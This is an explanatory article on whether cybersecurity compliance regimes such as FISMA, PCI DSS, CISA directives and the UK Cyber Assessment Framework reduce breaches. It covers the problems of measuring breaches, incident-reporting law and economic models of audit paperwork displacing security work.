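# Cybersecurity compliance and actual security: which rules reduced breaches and which rewarded paperwork

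## What a security compliance regime is and what it is meant to do

A security compliance regime is a set of security requirements and the evidence, checks and consequences attached to them. Governments impose them on their own departments and on companies that run essential services, and card companies impose one on businesses that take card payments. The results have been uneven. The US retailer Target obtained a certificate of compliance in September 2013 and lost the details of about 40 million payment cards later that year, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). But some mandates, often short orders to do one thing by a deadline, visibly changed what organisations did.

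Four regimes recur in the debate. FISMA, a 2002 US law that Congress rewrote in 2014, requires federal agencies to run information security programmes and report on them. PCI DSS is the security standard that card companies impose on businesses handling card data. CISA, the US agency that oversees the cybersecurity of civilian federal agencies, issues binding operational directives, which its *BOD 22-01* defines as compulsory directions to safeguard federal information and systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), a scheme for judging whether an organisation achieves stated security results.

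### How an intrusion unfolds, and what a control does

Intruders commonly get in through an email attachment that a member of staff opens, a stolen password, or a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. The first machine seldom holds anything valuable, so the intruder installs software that keeps the way in open and moves from machine to machine until one of them gives access to the customer database or the control system. The intruder can then steal data or disrupt operations. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), a paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, divides this sequence into seven phases, starting with research on the target, and calls it a kill chain.

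A control is a specific safeguard that an organisation must have, such as two-step login or a regular review of logs. Each control acts at a particular stage of an attack. An alert employee can spot the malicious email when it arrives. A patch, the supplier's correction to faulty software, stops the attacker from exploiting the flaw. An audit log does not stop the intruder, but someone who reads it may see what the intruder is doing in the final phase.

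Hutchins and colleagues conclude that attackers have no inherent advantage, because an attacker must complete every phase of an attack and a defender need only break one. Their own example suggests that the defender's job is harder than that. In December, defenders block a malicious delivery and find a previously unknown exploit in it. In March, the same attackers deliver the same exploit in a new way and get past the defences that worked in December. Some safeguard works each time, but not always the same one, and the defenders keep up only because they study every attempt and change their defences afterwards. A control loses value as attackers learn to get around it, and there are some routes it never covered. Even a fully patched server does not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

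Having a control is different from being secure. An organisation's security outcome is the intrusions it suffers, how soon anyone detects them, and the losses they cause.

### Why organisations left alone protect themselves too little

Organisations already have some reason to protect themselves, so compulsory security rules need a justification. The main one economists give is that much of the loss from poor security falls on other people. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), compare insecure computers to air pollution, because people who connect them to the internet do not bear the full cost. They cite the economist Hal Varian, who observed in 2000 that a rational consumer might pay $20 to save a hard disk but would hardly pay it to prevent an attack on Microsoft. At the time, a typical virus used the infected machine to attack a company's website.

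The stakes have risen since. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a supplier to the UK's National Health Service, with ransomware, software that locks up data until the victim pays. As a result, patients, who had no say in what Synnovis spent on security, had more than 11,000 appointments and procedures postponed, according to *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the impact assessment in which the UK's technology department (DSIT) justifies wider cyber rules.

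Who bears the loss can matter more than how much an organisation spends on security. US banks generally had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while UK banks could generally avoid refunds by insisting that their cash machines were secure. The UK banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to carelessness among staff who knew that complaints would not be taken seriously.

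Buyers are the other weak point, because they cannot tell how secure a product is. Anderson and Moore explain this with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market, in which a town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which. No owner of a good car will sell at the average price of $1,500, so the price falls towards $1,000 and only bad cars sell. Software buyers are in the same position, and often even the vendor does not know how secure the product is. Buyers will not pay extra for security they cannot check, so vendors have little reason to supply it.

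DSIT lists three further market failures: security is partly a public good, so it benefits people who paid nothing towards it; firms know too little about their own risks; and connected firms fail to coordinate on protections that would benefit them all. DSIT also says that advice has not worked. Some 72% of UK businesses call cybersecurity a high priority, but only 49% had done anything in the previous 12 months to identify their risks, and 12% had heard of two of the government's main guidance schemes. The figures come from a department arguing for its own bill. They show that voluntary guidance reaches few firms, but not that compulsory rules would make those firms secure. Market failure is a reason to intervene, but legal liability or insurance might work instead of a compliance regime or alongside one.

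The used-car argument applies poorly to federal agencies because they do not compete for customers. But when an agency loses citizens' records, those citizens suffer much of the harm, so the argument about other people's losses applies well.

### The five parts of a regime

Any compliance regime has five parts. The requirement is what the organisation must do or achieve, and the evidence is what it must produce to show that it has. An assessor, who may be an official, a hired firm or the organisation itself, judges whether the requirement is met. The consequence of failure may be a fine, lost business or an embarrassing report, or it may be negligible. Finally, somebody has to revise the rule as technology and attacks change.

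Patching a server shows how the parts fit together. A supplier announces a vulnerability and publishes a patch, and until administrators install it, attackers can use the flaw. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive of June 2026, makes the urgency depend on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the machine from the internet?
- Is the vulnerability in the KEV catalog, CISA's public list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used?
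- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attack give total or only partial control of the machine?

The requirement is that an agency fix a flaw within three days when all four answers point to danger, CyberScoop reports. The evidence comes from a quarterly attestation, a signed statement in which each agency lists the internet addresses it exposes, and from CISA's own scans (CISA, 2026). CISA is therefore the assessor, though it can directly check only the machines its scans reach and sees much less of the rest.

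Penalties for non-compliance have been the weakest part of the regime. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that the previous directive, from 2021, made agencies report their progress but did not penalise those that missed the deadlines. The requirements are quick to revise, because CISA can change agencies' duties by adding a vulnerability to the catalog, without redrafting the order. The 2026 directive updates two older ones and warns that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Within a week, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, had announced matching rules, mandatory by 7 December 2026.

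A UK government department with the same server would be assessed against NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, which sets no number of days. To earn "achieved", the department must deal "promptly" with announced vulnerabilities in all the relevant software and confirm its understanding through third-party testing. It can still earn "partially achieved" if it is prompt only about externally exposed vulnerabilities and leaves some others under temporary workarounds for an extended period.

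The evidence is largely prose. UK Government Security's *GovAssure detailed contributing outcome summary guidance*, written for the scheme that applies the CAF to government systems, calls for a summary of up to 1,500 words on each of the CAF's 41 outcomes. An independent reviewer can then raise or lower the department's self-assigned grade. The review appears to lead mostly to advice, judging by UK Government Security's *Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026), a sample report for a fictional ministry that ends with a table of risks and recommendations. NCSC revises the CAF by issuing new versions, most recently in August 2025.

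The American deadline leaves little room for dispute, but it covers only one control. The British wording covers far more of what keeps a server safe, but a reviewer has to judge what "promptly" means.

### Rules about means, plans and results

Requirements also differ in the stage of an organisation's work at which they intervene. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), the usual starting point for classifying them, sorts rules into those that intervene at the planning, acting or output stage.

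| What the rule prescribes | Coglianese and Lazer's term | A security example | Where they expect it to suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Technology-based | Install this patch within three days | Organisations are alike and their technology is stable |
| Plans and processes | Management-based | Assess your risks every year and write a security plan | Organisations differ and results are costly to measure |
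| Results | Performance-based | Keep losses of customer records below a set level | The regulator can measure results, or a good proxy for them, cheaply |

Coglianese and Lazer take their examples of management-based rules from outside computing. Since 1996, US meat and poultry processors have had to identify the hazards at each stage of production, set their own limits at the critical points, monitor them and keep records. This approach is attractive because a firm knows its own plant better than any inspector does, and its managers are more likely to respect rules they wrote. But a firm that knows how to reduce a danger may not want to pay for it, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably not carry out costly plans in the public interest unless the regulator finds a way to make them.

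Much then depends on whether the rule requires firms to write a plan, carry it out, or both. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but does not require them to follow it.

Many security rules are process requirements, which mandate an activity or a document, such as a risk assessment, rather than a result. They invite box-ticking, which means passing a check without achieving the protection it stands for. The NCSC lists symptoms of this problem among its signs of failure, including applying safeguards "from a control catalogue without consideration of how they contribute" to security.

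Coglianese and Lazer's criteria seem to favour management-based rules for security programmes as a whole, because organisations vary, technology changes quickly and data on outcomes are scarce. A narrow mandate, which requires one checkable action by a set date, can still work by prescribing the means, even where organisations are very different. For example, two departments that have only a make of server in common can fix it with the same patch.

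The CAF is harder to classify. NCSC describes it as a statement of outcomes, but many of these, such as effective board-level direction of security, are conditions inside the organisation. They are more informative than a completed form, but they are not results in Coglianese and Lazer's sense, meaning the harm that the public suffers or avoids.

### Three meanings of "compliance is not security"

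Critics of these regimes often say that compliance is not security. They can mean any of three things.

They may mean that the standard omits what matters, so an organisation can meet every requirement and still be breached through a route that none of them covers. PCI DSS, for instance, required two-step login for remote access to payment networks, but the Target billing system through which the intruders probably entered was "not technically related" to the payment terminals, as Senate Commerce Committee staff noted.

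They may mean that the check misses non-compliance, so an organisation passes without meeting a sound requirement. Perhaps the assessor checked a sample of machines that left out the non-compliant one, accepted an incorrect attestation, or visited in spring, before the control lapsed in summer.

Critics may also mean that compliance displaces better work, because people write documents about systems when they could be fixing them. Route Fifty's *FISMA*, an article from 2010, reports the charge that the law had bred a "culture of compliance" absorbed in paperwork. Seven years into the law, 21 of 24 major agencies still reported significant weaknesses in their controls. This is consistent with displacement but doesn't prove it, since the agencies might have done worse without the law. In a case that points the other way, the State Department began to score the risks on its systems continuously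 and held administrators responsible for the scores. It reported cutting the risk on its main unclassified network by about 90%, though this was the department's own measure of risk and not a count of intrusions. The department did this in addition to its FISMA duties, and according to the article, it probably could not have succeeded without the inventory of systems that FISMA required.

The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. Fixing a gap in the standard means adding a requirement, and fixing a weak check means requiring more evidence or a more independent assessor. Both add paperwork, which makes the problem worse if an organisation's staff are already too busy documenting to patch.

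A breach at a certified organisation also does not establish which complaint is right, or whether any of them is, because controls make a successful attack less likely but not impossible. To diagnose a particular case, an investigator must establish how the intruder got in and moved about, whether a requirement covered that route, and whether the organisation met it at the time. Investigators can often answer these questions from technical records. Displacement is the hardest of the three complaints to prove because those records cannot show what the security staff would have done with the time they spent on compliance.

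## Why cybersecurity rules check processes instead of results

It is hard to base cybersecurity rules on results because the measurements of those results are poor. The most direct rule would cap the number of breaches an organisation may suffer, or the losses it may cause other people, and let the organisation decide how to stay under the cap. That rule would need good measurements of breaches or losses, and some of these would stay poor however much a regulator spent.

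### What a count of breaches leaves out

A regulator can count only the breaches that somebody notices and reports. An intruder who copies a database leaves the original in place, so its owner may learn of the theft months later or never. Victims who do find out have reasons to keep quiet, since publicity can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. *UK cybercrime, victims and reporting* (Sikra et al., 2023), a review of academic and other literature, describes cybercrime as under-reported and concludes that crime-fighting units therefore cannot gauge its full extent. Roy Morgan, an Australian polling company, reported in 2026, based on a survey of individuals, that most cybercrime in Australia still goes unreported to the police. Companies may behave differently because they have more to lose from publicity but are more often legally required to report.

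Missing reports are especially misleading because the share of breaches an organisation misses depends on how good its security is. Suppose a new rule halves the true breach rate in an industry from 2% a year to 1%, and also requires monitoring that raises the share of breaches detected and reported from 40% to 80%. The recorded rate stays at 0.8%. A regulator who relied on the recorded rate would conclude that the rule had achieved nothing, and one who punished high recorded rates would give firms a reason to switch off the monitoring.

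The breach count also leaves out how many attacks an organization faced. A hospital with no breaches last year may have repelled fifty serious attacks or faced none. Nobody knows which, because blocked attempts blend into the automated scanning that reaches every machine on the internet, and an attacker who inspects a well-defended network and moves on may leave no trace. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), a review of 18 studies that link security measures to outcomes, points out that financial firms suffer many incidents despite investing in the best controls, because attackers target them more.

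Company size also distorts the comparison. In one study that Woods and Seymour reviewed, the number of internet addresses and domains a web-hosting company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse on its network. Adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A ranking of those companies by number of incidents would mostly have reflected their size.

Finally, attackers choose their methods and change them when defences change. Estimates that ignore this can overstate protection. One example is a study of Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme of basic safeguards. The researchers invented four firms and drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of ten thousand real ones. The scheme's controls wholly or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 that could have affected the firms. Woods and Seymour expect real protection to be well below that. The study assumed that firms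 patch promptly, which they often do not, and it drew vulnerabilities at random, whereas real attackers pick the ones that give them the most access for the least effort. Attackers only ever use about 5% of all vulnerabilities.

### How many organisations a fair test needs

Perfect reporting would still leave the problem that serious breaches are rare. Suppose organisations of a certain kind have a 2% chance of a serious breach each year, and a rule cuts that to 1%. A researcher who wants to detect the change compares a group under the rule with a similar group outside it. The standard approximation for the number of organisations needed in each group is:

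n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two breach probabilities. The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that if the rule made no difference, the study would wrongly find one only one time in twenty. The figure 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that if the rule really does halve the risk, the study will detect it four times in five. Filling in the numbers gives:

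n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The researcher therefore needs to follow about 2,300 organisations in each group for a year, and the comparison would depend on roughly 46 breaches in one group and 23 in the other. Halving the risk is a large effect. Detecting a smaller one, such as a fall from 2% to 1.8%, would require about 73,000 organisations in each group. Under-reporting also increases the number needed. If only half of all breaches come to light in both groups, the recorded rates are 1% and 0.5%, and the original comparison needs about 4,700 organisations in each group.

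A single firm's breach record is almost useless for judging its security. A firm with a 1% yearly risk has a 90% chance of avoiding a serious breach for a decade, and a firm with twice the risk has an 82% chance. A breach is better evidence than a clean record, but not by much. If the two kinds of firm are equally common, a firm that suffers a breach this year has a one-in-three chance of being the safer kind.

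Rules for government agencies are no easier to judge. With the same 2% and 1% risks, and treating each year as independent, detecting the difference would take about 96 years of data from the 24 major US federal agencies under the old rule and another 96 under the new one. Large agencies record enough lesser incidents for statistics, but better monitoring inflates those counts.

Measuring financial losses instead of breaches adds another difficulty, because losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that most are modest and a few are enormous. If 99 breached firms lose $50,000 each and one loses $50 million, the average loss is about $550,000. If the $50 million loss happens to fall in the following year instead, the average drops to $50,000, although no firm's security has changed.

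Researchers can get larger samples by studying more common events, such as infected devices, and Woods and Seymour found that academics tend to do so. But security teams often clean up an infected device before it leads to theft or disruption, so infections are a weak indicator of harm. Insurance claims always involve a real loss, but they are much rarer.

### What regulators inspect instead

Checking plans, controls and documents avoids most of these difficulties. An organisation can produce a risk assessment or a patching record whether or not anyone has attacked it, and an assessor can ask to see it at any time. Tyler Moore, Anderson's co-author on the economics of security, wrote in 2010 that banking rules imposed organisational requirements instead of technical prescriptions (quoted in Woods and Seymour). Such requirements, he wrote, depend less on fast-changing technology and make compliance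 easier to verify.

Inspection also has a statistical advantage, because a small sample from one visit to one organisation can give a reliable result. If an assessor checks 60 randomly chosen machines on a large network and all of them have the latest patch, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the network's machines lack it.

Inspection is also fairer than penalizing breaches, since a firm decides whether to patch its servers but has little influence over whether a foreign intelligence service targets them. An assessor who finds a missing control can have it fixed before anyone exploits the gap, whereas a penalty comes after customers' records have been stolen. The threat of a penalty may deter carelessness, but a manager who expects one serious breach in fifty years could reasonably accept the risk.

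A process requirement helps only if the process prevents harm, and regulators can seldom check that it does. To find out which controls work, they would need the same data they lack for judging breaches, so a useless requirement can stay in force for years alongside a useful one. In 2014 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a framework that encouraged organisations to plan their security around risk. In *Quantifying Risk*, a paper for the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, Bobrow (2021) credits the framework with changing how organisations across the economy talk about security, but complains that it gave security staff no tools to measure the risk.

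Checklists also fit poorly with the limited evidence available. Woods and Seymour conclude that results depend more on how an organisation implements a control than on whether it has one, but checklists most easily record whether it has one. Rules written without data on attacks can also misdirect effort. If attackers use one vulnerability in twenty, an order to patch everything within a fixed number of days makes organisations work mostly on flaws that nobody will exploit. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is one of the few public sources that regulators can use to limit such an order to the flaws attackers use.

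Inspection is probably the only workable way to judge a single organisation. The argument for relying on it is much weaker when judging whether a rule works, because a regulator can pool data from thousands of organisations, provided somebody collects it.

### What researchers could and could not estimate

Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk*, reviewed what was possible with the available data. They explain an organisation's losses by its level of security, the threat it faces and its exposure to attack. Nobody can observe these factors directly, so researchers have to infer them from things they can measure. Unpatched software, for instance, is a sign of weak security.

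The model helps explain why simple comparisons had suggested that organisations which spent more on security, or applied more updates, suffered more compromises. This pattern can appear even when security measures work, because firms that attract more attacks have reason to spend more on defence, and a breach often prompts firms to invest. Woods and Böhme found that once studies accounted for threat and exposure, security did help explain which organisations were compromised, especially when researchers used several indicators of security.

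Some estimates of harm were reasonably reliable. Neither typical nor extreme losses from cyber incidents looked exceptional, and stock markets were reacting less to incidents over time. Researchers still disagreed about whether data breaches were becoming more frequent. The question that matters most to a regulator is which security measures reduce harm, and Woods and Böhme concluded that an answer was "unavailable based on current evidence".

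The University of Innsbruck's *Quantifying Cyber Risk*, which describes the project that produced the review, says that current estimates left out some types of incident, notably ransomware. The estimates rarely gave a financial cost and could not show how risk varied with a firm's revenue or industry. Insurers were nevertheless selling cover against those incidents at prices that differed from firm to firm, so the project set out to infer the losses insurers expected from the prices they charged. The method is ingenious, but prices reflect what insurers believe about losses, and insurers may be wrong.

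Three years after the 2021 review, Woods and Seymour were able to rank some controls by their association with fewer incidents. They got further than the review mainly because they added industry reports, which drew on incidents that victims had never made public. Eleven of their 18 studies came from industry. Few of the 18 were designed to test cause and effect, and none was a randomised trial. The studies also tended to cover what was easy to measure. An external scan gives reliable data only about machines that face the internet, while a questionnaire covers everything but depends on honest and well-informed answers.

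*Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), a technical report, recommends research on indicators beyond total cost, such as AI-generated code in malware samples and discussion of AI tools on criminal forums. These indicators could give early warning of what attackers are doing, but they would not help a regulator tell a secure firm from an insecure one.

### Attempts to collect the missing data

The most ambitious attempt is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became US law in March 2022. Once its rules take effect, organisations in 16 sectors will have to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. In its proposed rule of April 2024, CISA estimated that 316,244 organisations would fall under the law and send 210,525 reports by the end of 2033. It estimated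 the cost at $2.6 billion, including $1.4 billion for industry. In principle, with that many organisations, fairly small changes in breach rates would be detectable.

The law uses both penalties and legal protections to discourage organisations from hiding incidents. CISA could demand information from an organisation that failed to report, issue a subpoena, and ask the Attorney General to enforce it in court. Federal contractors could lose the right to bid for work. The law also exempts reports from public-records requests and bars their use as evidence in enforcement actions, according to Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Poireault that the protection does not cover the underlying incident or answers given under subpoena. Under the proposal, victims would also have to keep logs and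 other evidence for two years, which should make it easier to establish later how an intruder got in.

The secrecy that makes reporting safer will also keep researchers from seeing the reports unless CISA publishes them in some form. Woods and Seymour see the law as an opportunity to build a public dataset, but they caution that too much detail could identify victims and invite further attacks. Even a full dataset of incident reports would cover only organisations that had incidents. To find out whether a control works, researchers must also know how many organisations without incidents had it.

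None of these duties is in force yet. CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for a final rule, and then a May 2026 target. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The rule reached the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

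The final text of CISA's incident reporting rule is not public, and the law firm Wiley wrote in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that it was unclear how much CISA had changed its proposal. Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope and a better fit with other federal reporting rules. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into improving that fit, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

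For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else. In November CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form that uses a standard vocabulary to describe attackers' behaviour. Mascellino notes that CISA did not say whether it would use the form under CIRCIA. The form should at least make the reports CISA receives easier to compare.

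In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to review US cyber strategy, proposed a Bureau of Cyber Statistics. This federal office would collect and publish figures on incidents, much as other agencies do for crime or employment. A 2021 Senate bill to create it did not become law, and the bureau remains a proposal. It would go further than CIRCIA because it could also survey organisations that had suffered no incident.

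Insurers have moved faster than either, and their claims data are the only source here that has already produced usable findings about particular controls. Brokers such as Marsh arrange policies with many insurers and can pool the claims, while younger insurers such as Coalition scan their customers' networks and compare the results with later claims. Woods and Seymour note that this happened without the public claims repository that early policy proposals had called for. They suspect that older insurers had always had enough claims, but either did not know how to collect data on security controls or kept what they learned to themselves. The resulting studies have no outside reviewers and often omit details of method. They also cover only organisations that buy insurance and miss incidents that an insurer resolves without a formal claim.

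The Cyber Safety Review Board instead studied single cases in depth, which doesn't require a sample. Bobrow had urged Congress in April 2021 to create a board to investigate cyber incidents, and President Biden set one up by executive order the next month. It included officials and private experts but could not compel anyone to give evidence. Its best-known report, published in 2024, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a 2023 intrusion into its email service and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

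An investigation like that can establish how an intruder got in and which safeguards failed, which a count of breaches cannot. But the board published three reports in three years, too few to show how common any failure was. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating the hacking group Salt Typhoon's intrusions into US telephone companies, which left that inquiry unfinished.

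## How preparing for the audit can displace security work

It is hard to prove from breach records that compliance displaces better work, but an economic model predicts when this should happen. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studied workers with several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. Its example was a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents feared they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, because the tests covered only basic skills. The paper showed that the opponents can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly, and that in some conditions the best contract is a fixed wage that ignores the scores.

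Similarly, some of a security team's work produces documents that an assessor can inspect, such as policies, risk assessments and training records. Other work, such as searching for intruders or talking a developer out of a risky design, leaves little that an assessor would ask for.

### A team with two kinds of work

Suppose the team spends d hours a week on documented work and u hours on undocumented work, and chooses them to maximise:

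b·d + s·u − C(d + u)

Here b is what the team gains from an hour of documented work, perhaps through bonuses or a smooth audit, and s is what it gains from an hour of undocumented work, which might include professional pride and fewer weekends lost to emergencies. C is the strain of the work. It depends only on total hours, so both kinds of work are equally tiring, and each extra hour adds more strain than the one before.

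For a team of ten people with C = (d + u)²/80, the 400th hour of the week costs about $10. If s is $10 and b is $9, the team does 400 hours of undocumented work and no documented work, because each hour of undocumented work brings more. If b rises to $11, the team does 440 hours of documented work and no undocumented work.

Suppose an hour of undocumented work saves the organisation $100 in expected losses and an hour of documented work saves $40. The change in b then cuts the weekly saving from $40,000 to $17,600, even though the team works 10% longer.

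The switch is so abrupt because the example gives every undocumented hour the same return. In practice, the first hour spent looking for intruders probably returns more than the three-hundredth. If the return starts at $20 an hour and falls by $1 for every 20 hours worked, raising b from $11 to $15 cuts undocumented work from 180 hours to 100, which is a smaller displacement but still a large one.

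Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how strongly an employer should reward the measurable task, which here is documented work. Ignoring measurement error, the best reward for an hour of documented work is its value minus the value of the undocumented work it displaces. If a documented hour is worth $40, an undocumented hour is worth $100, and each documented hour displaces 0.3 undocumented hours, the best reward is $40 − $30 = $10. If it displaces 0.4 hours or more, the employer should offer no reward.

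### When the documents help

Audit preparation and security work can also support each other. A list of every machine on the network is a compliance document, but people hunting for intruders need it too. The US State Department's continuous risk scoring probably depended on the inventory that FISMA had required.

To put this in the model, suppose an hour of undocumented work brings $4, plus 3 cents for every hour of documented work done that week. With b at $4, the team does 200 hours of each. Raising b, the reward for paperwork, to $6 increases documented work to 283 hours and also increases undocumented work, which nobody checks, to 217.

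The help has to be substantial, however. If each documented hour adds 1 cent instead of 3, the same rise in b cuts undocumented work from 100 hours to 25. The documents have to save the team more effort than they take to produce. An accurate inventory might do that, but a fourth copy of it in another agency's format would not.

Where the tasks do compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A large company can do this by hiring compliance staff to deal with assessors, but a company with two security staff cannot.

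### Goodhart's law and auditing as ritual

Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. People usually shorten this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, a firm that chooses to write a plan for handling incidents is probably careful. Once every firm must have a plan, careless firms copy a template, and an assessor learns much less from the plan.

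The multitask model predicts that effort will shift to the work that is measured. Goodhart's law implies that the people watching the scores may not notice, because the scores improve as the other work stops. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve the teacher's own performance rating. Someone who saw only the test results would have thought the teaching had improved.

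Both ideas assume that somebody wants the real result and has trouble measuring it. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gives a reason to doubt this assumption in *The Audit Society* (1999). He describes how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s and spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He attributes this growth to political demands for accountability and control, and calls the results "rituals of verification". He argues that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself, and that organisations rearrange themselves to be easy to audit.

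Power's argument helps explain why uninformative audits can persist. A minister or a board may mainly need to show that somebody checked, and an audit does that whether or not it improves security. But the argument is about auditing in general, so it doesn't establish that any particular security audit is uninformative. It is also harder to test than a prediction about how a team spends its hours.

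### How much time compliance takes

Warren (2024), in *Enhancing Cybersecurity by Eliminating Inconsistent Regulations*, told a congressional subcommittee that security teams at several large financial institutions spent more than 70% of their time on regulatory compliance, and their security chiefs spent 30% to 50%. Warren was testifying for the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, which used its survey to argue for simpler regulation. The testimony gives neither an average nor the number of firms that answered, but MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported the 70% as a figure for cyber teams across the finance sector.

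The hours a bank counts as compliance may also include security work, such as patching servers because a rule requires it. Warren's better evidence is that several banks paused new security projects, or preparations for threats from AI and quantum computing, until they had dealt with examiners' findings. Even this is ambiguous, because a finding may describe a real weakness that deserved to come first. Other banks kept their projects on schedule, but their staff worked exceptionally long hours and some left.

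The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has heard similar complaints. It convened 12 industry representatives for *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025), and between two and four of them said that compliance took upwards of 50% of their staff's time. A few also said that people hired to find and stop threats were often reassigned to compliance tasks. At a later panel of seven, summarised in *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), one participant asked, "Do I focus on compliance, or do I focus on securing my infrastructure?" Unlike GAO, the panellists had a stake in lighter regulation, and they spoke anonymously about their own organisations.

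The number of rules makes the complaints plausible. In July 2026 GAO counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. Eighty of them required companies to report incidents, security plans or the results of audits. GAO described the overlap as potential because no company is subject to all the rules and GAO did not measure how much work they duplicated.

### Four agencies, four sets of rules

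The best-documented case of wasted effort concerns US states, which receive tax, health, criminal and social security data from federal agencies and must meet each agency's standard for protecting it. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) compared the requirements of four agencies. Depending on the agency, 49% to 79% of the requirements set a value, such as a time limit, that differed from at least one other agency's.

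| Requirement | Medicare and Medicaid agency | FBI | Tax agency (IRS) | Social Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep audit records for | 10 years | 1 year | 7 years | 3 years, preferably 7 |
| Assess security controls | Every year | Every 3 years | Every year | No frequency set |
| Lock a user out after | 3 failed logins within 15 minutes | No more than 5 | No more than 3 within 120 minutes | 3 to 5 |

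A state could satisfy all four agencies in the table by following the strictest value for each rule, although GAO calls the values "conflicting". It would keep records for ten years, assess its controls annually and lock users out after three failed logins within two hours. Having to prove compliance repeatedly is the larger burden. None of the agencies had a policy for coordinating its assessments with the others, and states said they answered the same questions about passwords and network layouts in separate interviews. One state said it had to run several separate computing environments to meet the differing rules.

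GAO surveyed the security chiefs of 55 states and territories, and 50 responded. Twenty-four of them estimated that together they had gone through at least 188 assessments between 2016 and 2018, at a cost of $43.8 million to $67 million, or roughly $230,000 to $360,000 per assessment. In 97 of the 164 cases where a state could give an average, that average was more than 300 staff hours per assessment.

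These estimates come from people with an interest in the answer. The association of state chief information officers had made harmonising federal rules its top lobbying priority (NASCIO, 2020). But GAO's comparison of the rules does not depend on opinion, and the duplicated interviews are hard to defend as security work. The evidence that they displaced security work is weaker and consists largely of comments, such as one official's statement that dealing with the differences between the rules left less capacity for securing data across the state.

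### What compliance pays for

The team in the example lost protection because it would have done valuable work without any reward, which many organisations would not do. Suppose s is $1 instead of $10. With no reward for documented work, the team does 40 hours of security work a week and saves the organisation $4,000. With b at $11, it does 440 hours of documented work and saves $17,600. The rule that removes more than half of a careful firm's protection therefore more than quadruples a negligent firm's. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for a fixed wage also depends on people doing some of the work unprompted. A regulator can't assume that every firm will do so, although the negligent firm gains only if the documented work has some protective value.

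Security executives also say that compliance helps them get money for security. Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015), in *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, interviewed 40 executives, mostly security chiefs at large organisations. They most often chose risk reduction and compliance as the drivers of their security spending. Several said that citing a compliance duty was the most reliable way to get a project funded. A few industry representatives at GAO's 2025 panels likewise said it had been hard to persuade executives to invest in security before federal rules existed.

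Compliance matters most as an argument for security funding where senior management is least interested in security. Of four executives who said senior management did not support their security work, three relied mainly on compliance to win more money. Firms with unsupportive management had experienced no recent security problems, and their managers saw no reason to do more than regulation required. They would presumably have done less without the regulation.

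The most effective executives tended not to rely on compliance. One who had won a much larger budget always put the compliance argument last, because too many security programmes aimed for the minimum needed for "a check mark". A requirement can therefore make a negligent firm meet a minimum standard, but that minimum can also become the most the firm is willing to do.

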